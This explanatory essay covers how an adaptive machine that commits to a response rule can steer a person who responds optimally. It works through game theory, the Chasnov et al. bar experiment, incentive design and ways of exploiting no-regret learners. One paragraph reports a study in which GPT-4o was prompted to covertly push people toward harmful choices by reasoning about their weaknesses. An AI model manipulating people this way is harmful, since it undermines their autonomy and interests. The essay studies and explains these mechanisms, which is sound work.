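# How an adaptive machine can steer a person who responds optimally

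## What it means for a machine to steer a person who responds optimally

A machine steers a person when it behaves so that the person's best choice is also the one that suits the machine's goal. The person need not be careless, confused or deceived. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, and much of the mathematics involved is more than forty years old. Around 1980 the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho and colleagues began to treat incentives such as prices and taxes as a kind of feedback, in which an authority follows a rule for reacting to what people do. Computer programs that find such a rule by trial and error, while a person adapts to it, are newer.

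A small laboratory task shows the effect. A person looks at a black bar in a web browser and is told to keep it as small as possible. The bar's height depends on the mouse's left-right position and on a number that a program sets and the person never sees. After some searching, the person finds the position where the bar is shortest and stays there, since a move in either direction makes it taller. This follows the instruction, but the same position can also be exactly where the program's own score is best. The bar would vanish at another combination of mouse position and hidden number, which the person cannot reach.

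In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden used this task to test directly whether a learning program can bring people to the outcome that is best for the program, "even while the human responds optimally to their perceived cost landscape". The task is a game small enough to serve as a worked example for the terms in that question. Their 2023 preprint sets out the task and its mathematics in full.

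### Costs, rules and responses

Each player in the game has a cost function, a rule that gives the player a number for every combination of actions, and each player aims for a small number. (For the machine, "aims" means only that its designers wrote a program that lowers the number.) Write $h$ for the person's mouse position, from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right, and $m$ for the hidden number. The person's cost is

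$$c_H(h,m)=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

and the machine's is

$$c_M(h,m)=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm.$$

Chasnov and colleagues chose the fractions, which have no meaning of their own, so that the two players' goals would be neither identical nor opposed and rival predictions about the outcome would differ. The bar's height is the square root of $c_H$, which makes small differences easier to see without moving the lowest point.

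The person never sees the formula. They learn about it by moving the mouse and watching the bar, so what they learn depends on what the machine does meanwhile. If the machine keeps its number at −0.2, the bar is shortest at $h=-0.2$. If the machine instead copies the person, so that $m=h$ at every moment, the person's cost becomes $\tfrac25h^2-\tfrac{4}{25}h+\tfrac{12}{125}$, which is lowest at $h=+0.2$. The low point moves from left of centre to right of centre even though the cost function and the screen stay the same. The person's perceived cost landscape is the curve they explore with the mouse, which shows how their cost appears to vary with their own action, given what the machine does in response.

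"Stay at −0.2" and "copy" are both response rules (called policies in the technical literature), which are functions from the person's action to the machine's action. The person's best response is the action that gives them the lowest cost, given what the other player does or how it reacts. Chasnov and colleagues describe a response rule as a constraint on the person's problem. Of all the pairs $(h,m)$ that the formula covers, the person can reach only those on the rule's line, and they look for the pair with the lowest cost. Whoever chooses the rule therefore has considerable influence over which pair that is.

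The pair (−0.2, −0.2) is this game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own action alone. The person cannot shrink the bar by moving while the machine stays put, and the machine gains nothing by moving because its cost, for any given $h$, is lowest at $m=h$. Nash equilibrium is the natural prediction when both players act at the same time and neither commits to anything. Steering needs a commitment, and pay is a more familiar example of one than a bar.

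Take a worker for whom $h$ hours of work in a day bring $h^2$ pounds' worth of tiredness. An employer who promises £70 whatever the hours gets no work at all, since the worker takes the £70 and stays at home. An employer who promises £16 an hour gets eight hours, because at that point a little more work costs the worker exactly what it pays. And an employer who promises nothing for a shorter day and £70 for eight hours or more also gets eight hours: the tiredness comes to £64, and the worker ends up £6 ahead. The employer is the leader here, who commits first and anticipates the reaction. The worker is the follower, who responds to what the leader committed to. The employer who committed to a single sum got nothing for it, and the two who committed to a rule linking pay to hours got a full day. (Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium when the leader commits to an action,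 and a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium when the leader commits to a response rule.)

Public authorities do the same on a larger scale, through electricity prices, road tolls, subsidies and taxes. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies an authority that cannot dictate people's actions, so it commits to a rule that sets payments according to what they do. The paper proves that if the authority knows people's costs, and those costs curve in a suitable way, a rate per unit plus a lump sum is enough to bring about the actions it wants. For example, paying the worker above £16 an hour less a fixed £58 would again lead to eight hours of work and leave the worker £6 ahead. The hours depend on the rate, so the lump sum can be used to decide who gets the benefit.

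Mathematically, either a person or a machine can be the leader. In ordinary AI training, people lead. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the reward function a designer gives a learning system as the leader's commitment, and the behaviour the system learns as the follower's best response. In the bar task, software makes the commitment and a person responds.

### Optimal given the rule, and best overall

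The worker paid £16 an hour and the worker paid £70 a day both chose optimally, but the first came out £64 ahead and the second £6. An optimal response is the best choice available under the leader's rule, and the rule itself may still be a bad one for the person.

The bar game has the same gap. The person's cost falls to zero at the pair of actions (0.1, 0.7), but however skilled they are with the mouse, they can reach that pair only if the machine's rule passes through it. The formula gives the lowest cost the person can reach as 0.144 against the machine that stays at −0.2 and 0.08 against the machine that copies. At the machine's optimum, the pair (0, 0) where the machine's own cost is lowest, the formula gives the person a cost of 0.096. This is higher than with the copying machine but lower than at the Nash equilibrium, so whether the machine has made the person worse off depends on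 which outcome is used for comparison, and more than one choice is reasonable.

The worker can also stay at home, which costs nothing and pays nothing, so no employer can get eight hours of work for less than £64. A person's outside option is what they get by refusing or leaving. A participant in the bar task has hardly any outside option except abandoning the study, and the machine's rule does not have to leave them better off than they would be elsewhere.

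A person being steered may notice little, because a bar at its lowest reachable height looks like success. Chasnov and colleagues asked participants afterwards how well they had done, on a scale from −10 for perfect to +10 for failure, and the median answer was −6. That median covers 120 people across all the experiments, many of whom faced a machine that was not steering them to its own optimum. It is therefore decent evidence that people in this kind of task mostly feel successful, but weak evidence about how people feel when the machine does steer them to its optimum.

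Extra information does not reliably help either. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, ran a similar game with two displays and thirty people on each. Some participants saw a circle whose size gave their current cost. Others saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine's action stayed the same. The dots were accurate at that instant, but moving towards a lighter dot also changes the machine's action, so the cost there may no longer be low when the person arrives. People with the grid ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium than people with the circle. In this game, that equilibrium gives the person a higher cost than the outcome people approach when the machine reacts quickly. Isa and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the dots when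 they could not anticipate the machine's actions.

This makes the perceived cost landscape a slippery thing to display. The grid was a true picture of the person's costs with the machine frozen, and the landscape that matters for steering is the one a person learns by moving and letting the machine react. (The experiment covers one pair of displays and one input device, and as Isa and colleagues point out, in real settings people may not be able to observe their costs at all.)

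### Consequences, beliefs and wants

The employer who paid £70 for a full day changed what eight hours of work leads to, without lying to the worker or changing how the worker felt about money or tiredness. A machine can also influence what people do by changing what they believe about their options or what they want, but the central case here is influence through consequences.

Economists classify these influences slightly differently. Kamenica (2019) starts from the premise that preferences, technology and information drive behaviour, which gives three broad ways to influence it. Kamenica calls incentives the most straightforward way, and they include payments, threats of violence and the supply of goods that complement the desired action. Kamenica describes incentives as changing people's preferences over actions, but this doesn't require a change in their underlying tastes. A worker offered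 better pay comes to prefer a longer working day while liking money and disliking tiredness exactly as much as before.

Payment and persuasion can substitute for each other. *Paying and Persuading* (2025) models a sender who can both pay a receiver and control what the receiver learns. When they interact repeatedly, the sender pays only after achieving all it can by controlling information. Someone who saw only the receiver's actions would have trouble telling whether payment or persuasion had led to them.

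A conversational system steers a person mostly through their beliefs and wants. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) prompted GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to push people towards a particular harmful option without revealing the aim. The system scored 100 points if the person came to prefer that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The prompt also told the system to reason about each person's beliefs, desires, emotions and personality weaknesses. This kind of talk doesn't change the options, but it may change how the person sees them or how much the person cares about them.

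If a system can change what a person wants, there is no longer a fixed standard for judging whether the person or the system did well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines how to choose a notion of optimality when preferences can shift, perhaps legitimately. The bar task avoids this problem because the system influences the person through consequences. The person's cost function doesn't change, so "responds optimally" keeps a definite meaning.

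The person in the bar task can't see the machine's number, but the steering doesn't depend on a false belief. They believe correctly that moving a certain way makes the bar grow, and for any fixed rule, giving them the formula would leave the low point where it is. Disclosure could matter more over repeated rounds. A person who knew that the machine revises its rule based on their responses could take that into account, and Chasnov and colleagues grant that the machine's advantage might shrink against someone who reasoned this way.

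Influence through consequences ranges morally from road tolls to blackmail, both of which change what an action leads to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines coercion in terms of irresistible incentives, but concedes that some incentives are neither clearly resistible nor clearly irresistible. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which is about AI agents acting on one another, uses the word only for threatening and imposing costs. Whether the bar machine's conduct counts as manipulation depends on definitions that need a separate argument.

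The goal a machine serves is separate from how it steers a person. *Deep mechanism design* describes learning systems that refine social and economic rules to benefit people, while people adapt to them. Chasnov and colleagues consider exoskeletons and prosthetic limbs as well as threats to autonomy. Problems arise when the machine has a misaligned goal, meaning an objective whose best outcome differs from the person's.

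### What theory, experiments and observation can contribute

If the person optimises, theory can determine the outcome. For example, anyone can work out the low points at −0.2 and +0.2 from the cost function and the rule. But it takes an experiment to find out whether a stranger using a mouse can find the low point of an invisible curve within twenty seconds, and a game's costs do not always determine what people do. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned classic games into movement tasks, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating although both would be better off if both cooperated. Pairs of people ended up mostly at Nash solutions, but a single person who played both sides, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

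In the bar task the researchers assign the cost, so they know the best response and can measure how far each participant is from it. They couldn't do this with goals that people bring themselves. The drawback is that the assigned goal isn't the participants' own. Participants got a flat two US dollars for ten to fourteen minutes, however tall the bar, so the experiments can show whether people follow an assigned cost closely enough for a machine to steer them, but not what people would do with their own money or health at stake. The experiments can also test whether the machine can steer a person using only that person's actions, without ever estimating their cost function.

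Steering matters most on the platforms and assistants that people use every day. But outsiders don't know the user's cost function and usually don't know the system's objective, and it is hard to tell whether a given user responded optimally or what kind of influence moved them. The planner in Vasileiou and colleagues' work similarly has no access to people's costs and has to learn them from responses, so it occasionally issues trial incentives to see how people react. Researchers studying a platform from outside can rarely do that and have to work with whatever incentives the platform set.

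## Why a machine that commits to a rule can choose the outcome

Both cost functions in the bar game are public, so a few lines of algebra show where two optimising players end up under any arrangement between them. The outcome depends on who commits first, and whether they commit to an action or to a rule. A machine that commits to a single number does slightly better than at the Nash equilibrium, while one that commits to the right rule gets the lowest cost it could have reached if it had also controlled the mouse.

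### Four outcomes of the bar game

Setting the derivative of a player's cost with respect to its own action to zero gives its best response to a fixed action by the other player. This is $h=\tfrac13m-\tfrac{2}{15}$ for the person and $m=h$ for the machine. These two lines in the plane of action pairs cross only at (−0.2, −0.2), the Nash equilibrium.

To find a Stackelberg equilibrium, look along the follower's best-response line for the point where the leader's own cost is lowest. (The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the idea in 1934.)

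Suppose the person leads. The machine's best-response line is $m=h$, the copying rule, so the person does best at $h=0.2$. The person can lead this way without knowing any game theory. If the machine immediately copies every movement, a person who moves the mouse and watches the bar is already searching along the line $m=h$.

Now suppose the machine leads by holding its number still. The person settles at $h=\tfrac13m-\tfrac{2}{15}$, and substituting this into the machine's cost gives

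$$c_M=\tfrac{5}{18}m^2+\tfrac{2}{45}m+\tfrac{4}{225},$$

which is lowest at $m=-0.08$. The person then goes to $h=-0.16$. Chasnov and colleagues leave this outcome out of their list of equilibria, but it follows from their cost functions, and it is the right comparison for judging what a rule adds.

| Outcome | Person's action $h$ | Machine's action $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
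| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads with an action | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads with an action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Machine leads with a rule (machine's optimum) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's own optimum, for comparison | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

Leading can't hurt the machine, because it could always commit to −0.2 and get the Nash outcome. Being able to commit to a rule can't hurt it either, because a constant action is a rule with zero slope. How much each option helps depends on the game. In this game, committing to an action cuts the machine's cost by a fifth, and committing to a rule cuts it to zero. The person's cost also falls, from 0.144 in the Nash outcome to 0.108 when the machine commits to an action and 0.096 when it commits to a rule, although it would be lower still if the person led.

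### Why a slope does more than a number

A machine that holds its number fixed can bring the person to $h=0$ only by choosing 0.4, since $\tfrac13(0.4)-\tfrac{2}{15}=0$. But at the pair (0, 0.4) the machine's own cost is 0.08, four times what it is at the Nash equilibrium. The machine's number determines where the person goes and also enters the machine's cost directly. The value that is best for one of these effects is bad for the other, and −0.08 is the compromise between them.

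A rule with a slope separates the two jobs. Consider the rules $m=Lh$, which are straight lines through the machine's optimum. Whatever the slope $L$, the machine's number is 0 if the person stops at 0, so the designer can use the slope purely to decide where the person stops. Substituting the rule into the person's cost and minimising gives the person's best response, as Chasnov and colleagues show:

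$$h=\frac{22L-10}{35L^2-50L+75}.$$

The person goes to −0.133 when $L=0$ and to 0.2 when $L=1$. When $L=\tfrac{5}{11}$, the numerator is zero, so the person goes to exactly 0.

Under the rule $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$ the person's cost becomes

$$c_H=\tfrac{12}{125}+\tfrac{48}{121}h^2,$$

which is plainly lowest at $h=0$. The term in $h$ alone has disappeared, and it is worth seeing why. If the machine stood still at 0, moving the mouse left by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ would lower the person's cost by $\tfrac{2}{15}\varepsilon$. Under the rule, the same movement also lowers $m$ by $\tfrac{5}{11}\varepsilon$. Near this point each unit of $m$ is worth $\tfrac{22}{75}$ to the person, so they lose $\tfrac{22}{75}\times\tfrac{5}{11}\varepsilon$, which is $\tfrac{2}{15}\varepsilon$ again. The gain from moving and the loss from the machine's reaction cancel, and what remains is the squared term, which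 makes every move a bad one.

We can also see this geometrically. The contour of the person's cost through (0, 0) is the set of action pairs at which the bar is as tall as it is at (0, 0). This contour is an ellipse around the person's favourite pair (0.1, 0.7), and the bar is shorter everywhere inside it. The machine's rule is a line through (0, 0), and the person can choose any point on that line. If the line cuts into the ellipse, the person can do better by choosing a point inside. The line with slope $\tfrac{5}{11}$ is tangent to the ellipse at (0, 0) and stays outside it everywhere else, so (0, 0) is the best point the person can reach.

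Once the person has settled at 0, the machine's number is also 0, just as it would be if the machine always displayed 0. If it did always display 0, the person would move to −0.133 and lower their cost to 0.087. Under the rule, the same move makes the machine's number fall to −0.061 and the person's cost rise to 0.103. The person therefore stays at 0 because of how the machine would react to moves they don't make. An observer who saw only the resting point could not tell that there was a rule.

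The slope doesn't have to be exact. With $L=\tfrac12$, which is 10% too steep, the person goes to 0.017 and the machine's cost is about 0.0002, still roughly a hundredth of its cost at the Nash equilibrium. This tolerance helps a machine that has to find its rule by trial and error.

Rules of other shapes would also work in theory. The machine could show 0 when the mouse is at exactly 0 and −1 everywhere else. The person would then be at least 0.51 worse off at any other position, so 0 would be their best response. But someone exploring with a mouse would be very unlikely to land on that exact point, and the height of the bar wouldn't guide them towards it. The employer who pays £70 for eight hours or more and nothing for less uses a jump like this successfully because the worker can read the contract. A smooth rule is much better for a person who has to discover the rule by moving the mouse.

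In symbols, write $\pi$ for a rule and $r(\pi)$ for the person's best response to it. A reverse Stackelberg equilibrium is then

$$r(\pi)=\arg\min_h c_H(h,\pi(h)),\qquad \pi^*=\arg\min_\pi c_M\big(r(\pi),\pi(r(\pi))\big).$$

Formula (16a) in the 2023 preprint by Chasnov and colleagues has $c_H$ where it should have $c_M$. As printed, the formula would have the machine adopt whichever rule is best for the person. The proof later in the preprint correctly uses the machine's cost.

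### Which problems a leader can solve this way

The theory so far applies to any leader, whether or not it is a machine. A problem is incentive-controllable if some rule brings about the leader's optimum even though the follower pursues only its own interests, and linearly incentive-controllable if a straight-line rule is enough. *Transactive Energy System* (2019) explains this distinction for a coordinator that sets electricity prices. Yu-Chi Ho, Peter Luh and R. Muralidharan used the phrase "incentive controllability" in the title of a 1981 paper. In 1982, Ho, Luh and Geert Jan Olsder published a control-theoretic account of incentives, and Ying-Ping Zheng and Tamer Başar worked out when a straight-line rule is enough.

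*Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) reduces the leader's task to two conditions. The follower's best choice under the rule must be the action the leader wants, and the rule must return the leader's desired action when the follower makes that choice. In *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games* (2016), Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn express this geometrically, as a rule that must pass through the target and avoid every other point where the follower's cost is no higher than at the target.

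If the rule can take any shape, a suitable one exists exactly when, for every other action the follower might take, the leader has a reply that would leave the follower worse off than at the target. The leader therefore cannot hold the follower to an outcome worse than the follower could guarantee itself whatever the leader did.

Zheng and Başar's result concerns affine rules, whose graph is a straight line, or a flat plane if there are more actions. As Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012) report in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II*, a survey of the field, it requires the follower's cost to be smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), with real curvature at the target, and it requires the leader's action to make a difference to the follower's cost there. The slope is then

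$$L=-\frac{\partial c_H/\partial h}{\partial c_H/\partial m},$$

with both derivatives taken at the target. In the bar game they are $\tfrac{2}{15}$ and $-\tfrac{22}{75}$ at (0, 0), which gives $\tfrac{5}{11}$ again. (One equation in the 2016 paper by Groot and colleagues lacks the minus sign, although the general theorem later in the paper has it. The sign matters. With a slope of $-\tfrac{5}{11}$ the person would go to about −0.19, and the machine's cost would be 0.057, nearly three times its cost at the Nash equilibrium.)

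The formula also works for other targets, including ones a decent designer would not choose. If the machine's number can range freely, the rule $m=-0.5-\tfrac59(h+0.5)$ makes the person's best response lead to (−0.5, −0.5), where their cost is 0.276, almost twice their cost at the Nash equilibrium. According to the 2012 survey, the literature does not account for how good the solution is for the follower. This omission is reasonable when the follower is a valve or a lower-level controller, but more serious when it is a person.

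Later work relaxes the conditions. The 2016 paper drops the requirement that the follower's cost be smooth, and replaces curvature at the target with a weaker property. Consider the set of points that are at least as good for the follower as the target. Some flat surface must touch this set at the target and nowhere else. If the set has a corner there, a whole range of slopes may work, because many different lines can touch the corner without entering the set. The leader also has more rules to choose from when it controls several quantities at once, and Groot and colleagues suggest picking one that copes well with small mistakes by the follower. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (Worku, Tsegaw and Kassa, 2022) extends the affine result to a chain of three players. The top player's rule gives the middle player a reason to adopt a rule that leads the bottom player to the action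 the top player wanted.

Steering is generally harder than this suggests. Groot and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is strongly NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. The usual approach is to pick the target first, normally the leader's own optimum, and then look for a rule that reaches it. This makes the bar game tractable. The bar game is also a favourable case because it has one leader and one follower, the setting in which *Transactive Energy System* reports that a large class of problems is incentive-controllable. With several followers, most of the work in the survey assumes that they settle into a Nash equilibrium among themselves, and the leader has to steer the group.

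The biggest assumption is that the leader knows the follower's cost function. According to the survey, the leader generally can't compute its best outcome when the follower has information that the leader lacks. It can try rules repeatedly and learn from the responses, but only where a run of poor results at the start is acceptable. Groot and colleagues suspected in 2012 that in real control problems it might be more practical to make the follower disclose its cost function. Learning from responses is easier for a machine that interacts with the same person many times a minute, because bad early rounds matter little. The bar machine finds its slope this way.

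### Where steering fails

The affine formula has $\partial c_H/\partial m$ in the denominator, so it breaks down wherever the machine's action makes no difference to the person at the margin. Suppose the machine's optimum were at (0, 0.63) instead of (0, 0). For a person at $h=0$, a number of about 0.63 is the best one the machine could show, so small changes in it, up or down, leave the bar practically unchanged. The person gains by moving right, and no gentle reaction by the machine can offset that gain. A straight rule fails there whatever its slope, and so does any smooth one. A sudden jump could still work in theory, because a large change in the number does hurt the person. If the machine's action never affected the person's cost at all, even a jump would be useless, and the person would do whatever they would have done alone. (There is one harmless exception. At the person's own optimum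 both derivatives are zero, and the person stays there without any incentive.)

Limits on the machine's actions also matter. Suppose the hidden number must lie between 0 and 1. The machine then can't follow the rule $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$ when $h$ is negative, because the rule requires negative numbers there. The person moves to $h=-0.133$, which lowers their cost from 0.096 to 0.087 and leaves the machine with a cost of 0.018. No other rule would help, since at $h=-0.133$ no number between 0 and 1 can raise the person's cost above 0.087. If the range extended slightly further, down to −0.05, the machine could follow the tangent rule to that limit and then stay there, and (0, 0) would again be the person's best option. However, the person's cost would have a second low point of 0.100 at $h=-0.15$, and someone searching by trial and error might stop there.

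Limits also cap the cost that a rule can impose on the person. If the number has to stay between −1 and 1, a person who keeps the mouse at about −0.47 never incurs a cost above 0.514, so no rule can hold an optimising person above that level. According to the survey by Groot and colleagues, most results in the literature ignore constraints like these. In their 2016 paper, they use the unconstrained conditions as a first filter, after which the leader has to check whether any candidate rule satisfies the actual limits.

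Tangency is a local property, and a rule that looks right near the target can pass through somewhere much better for the person further away. In the bar game this can't happen, because the person's cost is a single bowl and any straight line across a bowl has just one low point. Groot and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimisation software whose contours bend like a banana, and observe that an affine rule can't reach several of the targets a leader might want. To see how this goes wrong, let the person's cost be

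$$(1-h)^2+100(m-h^2)^2$$

and let the target be (0, 0.1), where the cost is 2. The tangent rule is $m=0.1+0.1h$. A person who follows it to $h=0.37$ arrives in the valley of the banana, where the cost is about 0.4, and has no reason to go back. Every other straight line through the target fails too, since it crosses the contour instead of touching it. The leader would need a curved rule or a jump, and the survey notes that theorists have hardly considered nonlinear rules outside particular numerical examples.

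A rule also has to be credible. Its effect depends on reactions that the machine never has to carry out if the person behaves as expected, and carrying them out raises the machine's own cost. Suppose the person moves to $h=0.2$ and stays there. The rule calls for $m=0.091$, which gives the machine a cost of 0.026, whereas copying the person would give it a cost of 0.020. The person's cost is 0.112 under the rule but would drop to 0.080 if the machine switched to copying, so a person who expects the switch has good reason to wait for it. If the machine always minimized its own cost given the person's latest move, it would copy the person, and the person would be the leader.

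Committing to an action has the same weakness. With the person at −0.16, the machine could lower its cost from 0.016 to 0.013 by moving its number from −0.08 to −0.16. But then the person would want to move too, and if both kept adjusting this way, they would end at the Nash equilibrium.

*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* notes in its review of earlier work that control theorists have studied the credibility of incentives as a topic in its own right. The 2012 survey describes strategies that switch to a punishment mode after the follower misbehaves, and criticizes the field for not having worked out how much the punishment costs the leader. Software has an advantage in credibility because a program that computes $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$ sixty times a second will keep applying that rule however much the person resists or pleads. It loses this advantage if the designers have also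 told it to keep reducing its cost from moment to moment, because it will then abandon the rule whenever following it would raise that cost.

Finally, the person may be able to leave. If the participant in the bar game has a button that ends the trial at a fixed cost of 0.080, they will press it rather than accept the machine's optimum, which would cost them 0.096. To keep them, the machine has to aim at a pair of actions that costs them no more than 0.080. The best such pair for the machine is roughly (0.023, 0.068), where its own cost is 0.0013. The exit therefore lowers the person's cost from 0.096 to 0.080, which is as good for them as leading, but the machine loses very little and still chooses the outcome. An exit ends steering altogether only when keeping the person costs the machine more than losing them.

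That comparison is clearest when the incentive is a payment. Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation*, study a leader who offers the follower a share of the leader's own payoff in return for a different action. The follower can always decline and take its ordinary best response, so accepting must leave it at least as well off. Srisawad and colleagues call a game non-beneficial when no offer is worth making. They also consider leaders who can't spend more than they receive in the round, which rules out some offers that would otherwise be worth making.

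*Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026) points out that the earlier theory generally didn't count incentive payments as a cost to the leader. This omission is harmless for the bar machine, whose rule costs it nothing at its optimum, but it matters a great deal for the employer, who has to pay at least £64 to get eight hours of work under any contract. If those hours bring in only £60, the employer knows which rule would work but is better off not using it.

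## Who leads when the person and the machine both learn

The employer in the pay example leads by writing a contract before the work starts. Most software has no such contract with its users. Both sides keep adjusting to each other without announcing anything, but one can still end up leading. Which one leads depends on how fast each side adjusts and what each side counts as the result of a move.

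### Fast machines follow

Suppose the bar machine keeps adjusting its number in whichever direction lowers its own cost, given the mouse's current position. If it adjusts much faster than the person moves, it in effect becomes the copying machine, so the person leads and settles at $h=0.2$. This speed doesn't help the machine, whose cost is the same as at the Nash equilibrium, but it lowers the person's cost.

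This depends on the person judging each move after the machine has reacted. *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden) starts with learners who improve their own scores step by step as if the other player's action were fixed. In the bar game, two such learners can settle only at the Nash equilibrium, however fast each one learns. The paper then gives learners a conjecture, a guess about how the other player will respond. A person with a mouse can form one by waiting to see what the bar does.

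A simple model covers the speeds in between. Say that when the person judges a small move, the machine has covered a fraction $s$ of the distance to its new resting place. The person then settles at

$$h=\frac{11s-5}{5s+25},$$

which runs from −0.2 when $s=0$ to 0.2 when $s=1$. On the way it passes through 0, the machine's optimum, at $s=\tfrac{5}{11}$. So a machine could in principle steer with nothing but a well-chosen adaptation rate. It would be a fragile method, though, because $s$ also depends on the person's patience. Someone who waits a moment longer before judging the bar sees more of the reaction and settles further to the right.

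In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study decision-makers who train a model on people's data while those people change their data to get a better result. They prove that who leads depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. If the filter's owner retrains it every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them, and they do best to write emails that will lead to a favourable new one. Zrnic and colleagues also cite a report of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logged on again.

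The theorem is that if the decision-maker and the people update at sufficiently different speeds, they reach the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. A platform that can choose how often it retrains can therefore choose who leads, and it may prefer to follow.

One of their examples, in its simplest form, has a bank that predicts repayment by multiplying an applicant's score by a weight. Applicants can inflate the score by up to 2 units. If they inflate it by $\mu$, a bank that retrains quickly ends up with a weight of $1/(1+\mu^2)$, so their predicted repayment rises by $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$. Inflating by 1 gains them 0.5 and inflating by 2 only 0.4, so applicants who lead stop at 1. When the bank leads, applicants take the posted weight as given and inflate by the full 2. The bank then does best with a weight of 0.2, the applicants gain 0.4, and the bank's avoidable error is 0.4 instead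 of 0.25. Both sides are better off when the applicants lead. (This relies on the bank's formula having no constant term, since a bank with one could simply subtract the inflation.)

To lead, the machine has to apply a rule such as $m=Lh$ instantly but keep the slope $L$ fixed until the person has settled. It then tries another slope, waits for the person to settle again, and compares its costs. Its cost after the person settles is 0.018 with $L=0$ and 0.011 with $L=0.1$, so it keeps increasing $L$. If it instead revised $L$ after every mouse movement to lower its cost at that moment, $L$ would drift to 1, and the machine would be copying the person again.

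### Learners who can't regret anything

A leader can also exploit the way the other player learns. Computer scientists call the two players the optimiser and the learner, and count payoffs, so that larger numbers are better. Write $a_t$ for the optimiser's action in round $t$, $b_t$ for the learner's, and $u_L$ for the learner's payoff. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,b_t),$$

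which is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, against the same sequence of moves. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero over a long game, whatever the optimiser does. Several standard algorithms have this property. One of them, exponential weights, makes an action more likely the more it would have earned in the past.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much an optimiser can get out of such a learner. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the optimiser earns by leading with the best possible mixture of actions. Under mild conditions the optimiser can get practically this much per round just by repeating that mixture (slightly adjusted to break ties) until the learner has adapted. In some games it can get far more, as the table below shows.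 In each cell the optimiser's payoff comes first. (Deng and colleagues have a small unspecified quantity where this version has 0.1.)

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like the outcome to be Bottom and Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimiser a payoff of −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most zero in every column. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

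Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner plays Left, whose total reaches 50, while Right stays at 0 and Mid falls to −500. Then the optimiser switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 a round and drops to 0 after 50 rounds, so the learner changes to Right and stays there. Mid would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its losses from the first half keep it behind until the end. The optimiser collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 in all.

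The learner's total is 0, and no single action would have given it more than 0 over the whole game, so it has no regret. Always picking the action with the highest total so far is not a no-regret method against every opponent, but randomised versions such as exponential weights are, and they behave much the same here. Deng and colleagues prove that this plan works against every mean-based learner, one that rarely plays an action whose total is well behind the best.

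The learner has high swap regret, which is how much it would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another in just the rounds where it played the first. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained it 450. Against a learner with no swap regret, the optimiser can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run. In the rounds where such a learner played Right, Right must have been close to a best response to the optimiser's average mixture over those rounds, because otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping it. The optimiser could then have committed to that mixture and had the same payoff, so its average payoff over those rounds can't beat the best commitment. The same argument applies to the learner's other actions.

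The Stackelberg value is also the most the optimiser can get against any no-regret learner when the players' interests are strictly opposed, or when the learner has only two actions. The trick in the table therefore doesn't work against a learner with two actions, although the optimiser can still get its Stackelberg value.

Results that hold "in the long run" can take a long time to apply, and until then a follower's small mistakes can give the leader much larger gains. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a game where the Stackelberg value is zero but a learner with regret $r$ per round can let the leader gain up to $r/\varepsilon$ per round, where $\varepsilon$ is the small amount the learner loses by choosing the leader's preferred action. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a learner just 0.001 per round short of optimal can let the leader gain up to 0.1 per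 round. Hartline also reports an older result in which a seller facing a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm can extract the buyer's entire surplus, which is more than any single-round monopolist could.

### How hard exploitation is

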